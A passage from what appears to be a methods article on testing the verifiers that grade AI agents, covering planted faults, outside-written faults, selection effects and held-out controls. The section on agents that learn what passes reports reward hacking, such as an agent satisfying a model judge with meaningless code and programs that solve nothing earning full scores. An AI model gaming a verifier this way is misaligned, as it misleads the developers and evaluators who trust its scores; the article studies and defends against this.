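On this benchmark, using mutants led to an overestimate of how many errors a verifier without end-to-end tests would miss. Some of the difference arises because the mutants cover fewer tasks and 105 of the rejected submissions crashed, ran out of time or didn't compile. But leaving out those 105 raises the submissions' figures only to 25% and 8%. A more likely explanation is that each mutant has one fault, while a failed submission often has several. A submission that mishandles the network may also get a simple calculation wrong, and a unit test will reject it for that second error. Single-fault corruptions are therefore good for finding gaps in a verifier, but using them can lead to overestimates of how often those gaps affect a score.

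The gaps still had a large effect on scores. Without the end-to-end tests, the eleven pass rates would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher. Of the 493 submissions that passed all the other tests, 209 failed an end-to-end test. The ranking would also have changed, with Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting moving from fourth place to second. But every pair of agents that would have swapped places was statistically tied under the full tests, so the swaps matter less than the inflated scores.

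The size of the inflation also depends on how La and colleagues wrote the tests. They put each check at the simplest level that could observe the requirement, so some tasks have few or no simple tests. One task's only test is end-to-end, and without it all eleven submissions would have passed just by compiling. A team that couldn't use end-to-end tests would have written more tests at the other levels. On tasks that also had integration tests, 26% of the submissions that passed the simpler tests failed an end-to-end test, compared with 42% overall.

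The team had revised the tests after looking at failures from earlier runs of the same eleven agents. To avoid grading attempts that had shaped the tests, it then froze them and had every agent attempt every task again. Two game developers reviewed 195 of the new submissions and eventually upheld every verdict. This is better evidence about real submissions than the 97%, but the 195 submissions came from only 39 tasks, and if about a quarter of them passed, the developers checked fewer than 50 passes. Both developers judged the same 30 submissions and at first disagreed on three, so one of them must have initially disagreed with the tests in each of those cases.

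### Faults from someone who didn't write the tests

People tend to plant faults they have already thought of, and they have usually written tests for those same faults. For example, the first version of Xu and Tao's suite for checking an agent's message display met the usual standard by accepting a correct program and rejecting a thoroughly broken one. Xu and Tao then planted five single faults, one for each group of checks, and the suite missed one. After they added a twelfth check, it caught all five.

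The outside reader knew how the system worked and had seen the titles of the checks, but not the test inputs. Xu and Tao froze the suite before this test and published its hash, so anyone could confirm they hadn't changed it afterwards.

They call the five out of ten a challenge-set score and warn against treating it as a detection rate. The reader was trying to get past the checks, so these faults may be harder to catch than programmers' accidental ones. With only ten faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Still, the contrast with five out of five is a reason for caution about any figure that rests on faults the suite's author wrote, including the 95% that Chen measured with faults he planted himself.

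The existing inputs had never activated three of the five missed faults, so stricter checks alone wouldn't have caught them. Xu and Tao instead listed seven ways inputs could differ, such as whether a repeated update arrives immediately or after another update. The suite covered two of the seven. Before writing any new inputs, they predicted in writing which missed fault each of the other five would expose. They then added one input for each and kept the old rules for judging the results. The new inputs exposed all five faults, as predicted.

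The suite now catches all ten faults, but Xu and Tao don't present this as a new measurement, because they derived the list from the faults the suite had missed. Evaluators can use the same method for agent verifiers. For the refund task, the list might include whether a wrong amount begins with the same digits as the right one, whether the customer writes again after the refund, and whether anything outside the refunds table changes. A control suite with many wrong amounts but no change outside the refunds table has an obvious gap, however high its detection rate.

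### Agents that learn what passes

The error rate can also rise without any change to the verifier, because people use verdicts to choose attempts, agents and training data. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are correct, the verifier wrongly accepts another 5%, and it rejects the remaining 85%. Its false-accept rate is 5/90, or 5.6%. Now the developer lets the agent try each task up to ten times and keeps the first attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent and the odds are the same on every task, the results are:

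| | One attempt | First pass in up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 15% | 80% |
| Correct | 10% | 54% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 27% |
| False-accept rate for the attempts that the developer keeps | 5.6% | 58% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, so a control suite that accurately represented the agent's single attempts would give a false-accept rate of 5.6% for both. But with ten tries, an agent that fails is likely to produce at least one wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and the developer then keeps that attempt. On tasks that the agent can't solve at all, every accepted attempt is wrong.

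Training can make the problem worse. If the developer trains the agent to imitate its passing attempts, a third of the examples will be wrong. An agent that learned from them perfectly would stop producing attempts that the verifier rejects, so the verifier would accept all of its wrong attempts. In practice, an agent can learn a trick that works on many tasks faster than it learns to solve them. For example, the agent that Meta's team trained on Gaia2 learned to satisfy the model judge with meaningless code.

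Zhang and colleagues make the same point about systems that improve themselves by keeping whichever version scores best: if the verifier has a flaw, the system optimises for the flaw instead of the task. They also note that programs that solve no tasks have earned full scores on major agent benchmarks.

Milder selection happens whenever a developer tries twenty prompts and publishes the best score. Some prompts lead to more correct attempts, and others to more attempts that the verifier wrongly accepts. Both raise the score, so the prompt with the best score will tend to have a higher false-accept rate than the average prompt. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it and the agent knows nothing about the verifier.

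### Held-out controls and labelled runs

One remedy is to set aside some controls before repairing the verifier and use them only once, after the repairs. These controls should contain different kinds of error from those used for the repairs. If the evaluator repairs the verifier using erroneous refunds of $88 and then tests it on erroneous refunds of $89, the second set adds almost nothing. Holding back all the controls produced by one corruption operator would be better, or all those for a group of tasks if the same repair could affect many tasks.

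Zhang and colleagues did something similar with Veritas, designing it on tasks from τ²-Bench and SWE-bench Verified and then freezing the main design before testing it on two terminal benchmarks. Its verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts (maximum 1) was 0.79 and 0.72 on the first two benchmarks and 0.47 and 0.55 on the new ones. Much of the drop is probably due to harder tasks, because agreement also fell for the agent program Codex CLI, which they hadn't tuned on any of these benchmarks, from 0.69 and 0.60 to 0.39 and 0.35. An evaluator who finds a lower detection rate on held-out controls can make the same comparison by running both sets of controls on a verifier that nobody has repaired.

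If one person writes all the controls, the held-out ones will share that person's blind spots, so it helps to have someone else write some of the held-out ones. That second person should get the task statement and everything the agent can consult, but not the existing controls. If they also see the verifier's code, they will find more faults, but the detection rate will be an even weaker guide to how well the verifier catches ordinary mistakes.

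Neither remedy shows how often agents make each mistake. People have to label real runs to find that out, as Meta's team did with 450 runs to test its Gaia2 verifier. The evaluator can draw separate random samples of passes and failures. If the main worry is false accepts, most of the labelling should go to the passes, especially when the agent fails most tasks. If 5 out of 100 randomly chosen passes are wrong, the share of wrong passes is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 11%. The labellers shouldn't see the verdicts, because they may look for reasons to agree.

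These labels apply to the agents that produced the runs, so the evaluator needs a fresh sample of passes after further training or a change in the number of attempts allowed. A developer who trains on a verifier's verdicts can also keep a second, separately written verifier out of the training. If the score on the first keeps rising while the score on the second stays flat or falls, the agent may be learning to exploit the first, which is a reason to read the transcripts.

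Real mistakes can also show whether the constructed ones are any good, with a version of Just and colleagues' method:

1. Find a wrong attempt by a real agent that the verifier accepts.
2. Repair the verifier so that it rejects this attempt.
3. Rerun the existing corruptions and see whether the repaired verifier rejects any that it used to accept.
4. If it doesn't, no existing corruption would have led the evaluator to this fault, so add one that does.

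Suppose an agent issues the right refund but tells the customer, "I cannot refund the $80," and the message check passes it. The evaluator repairs the check to reject refusals. Three of the seven corruptions of the refund solution originally passed: the message that promises $800, the message that names the wrong card, and the skipped order lookup. All three still pass after the repair, so none of them would have revealed this gap in the check. If the agent had instead promised $800, a repair that rejected its message would also have rejected the corruption that makes the same promise. The evaluator can repeat this for twenty or thirty real mistakes to estimate what share of agents' mistakes the corruptions cover.
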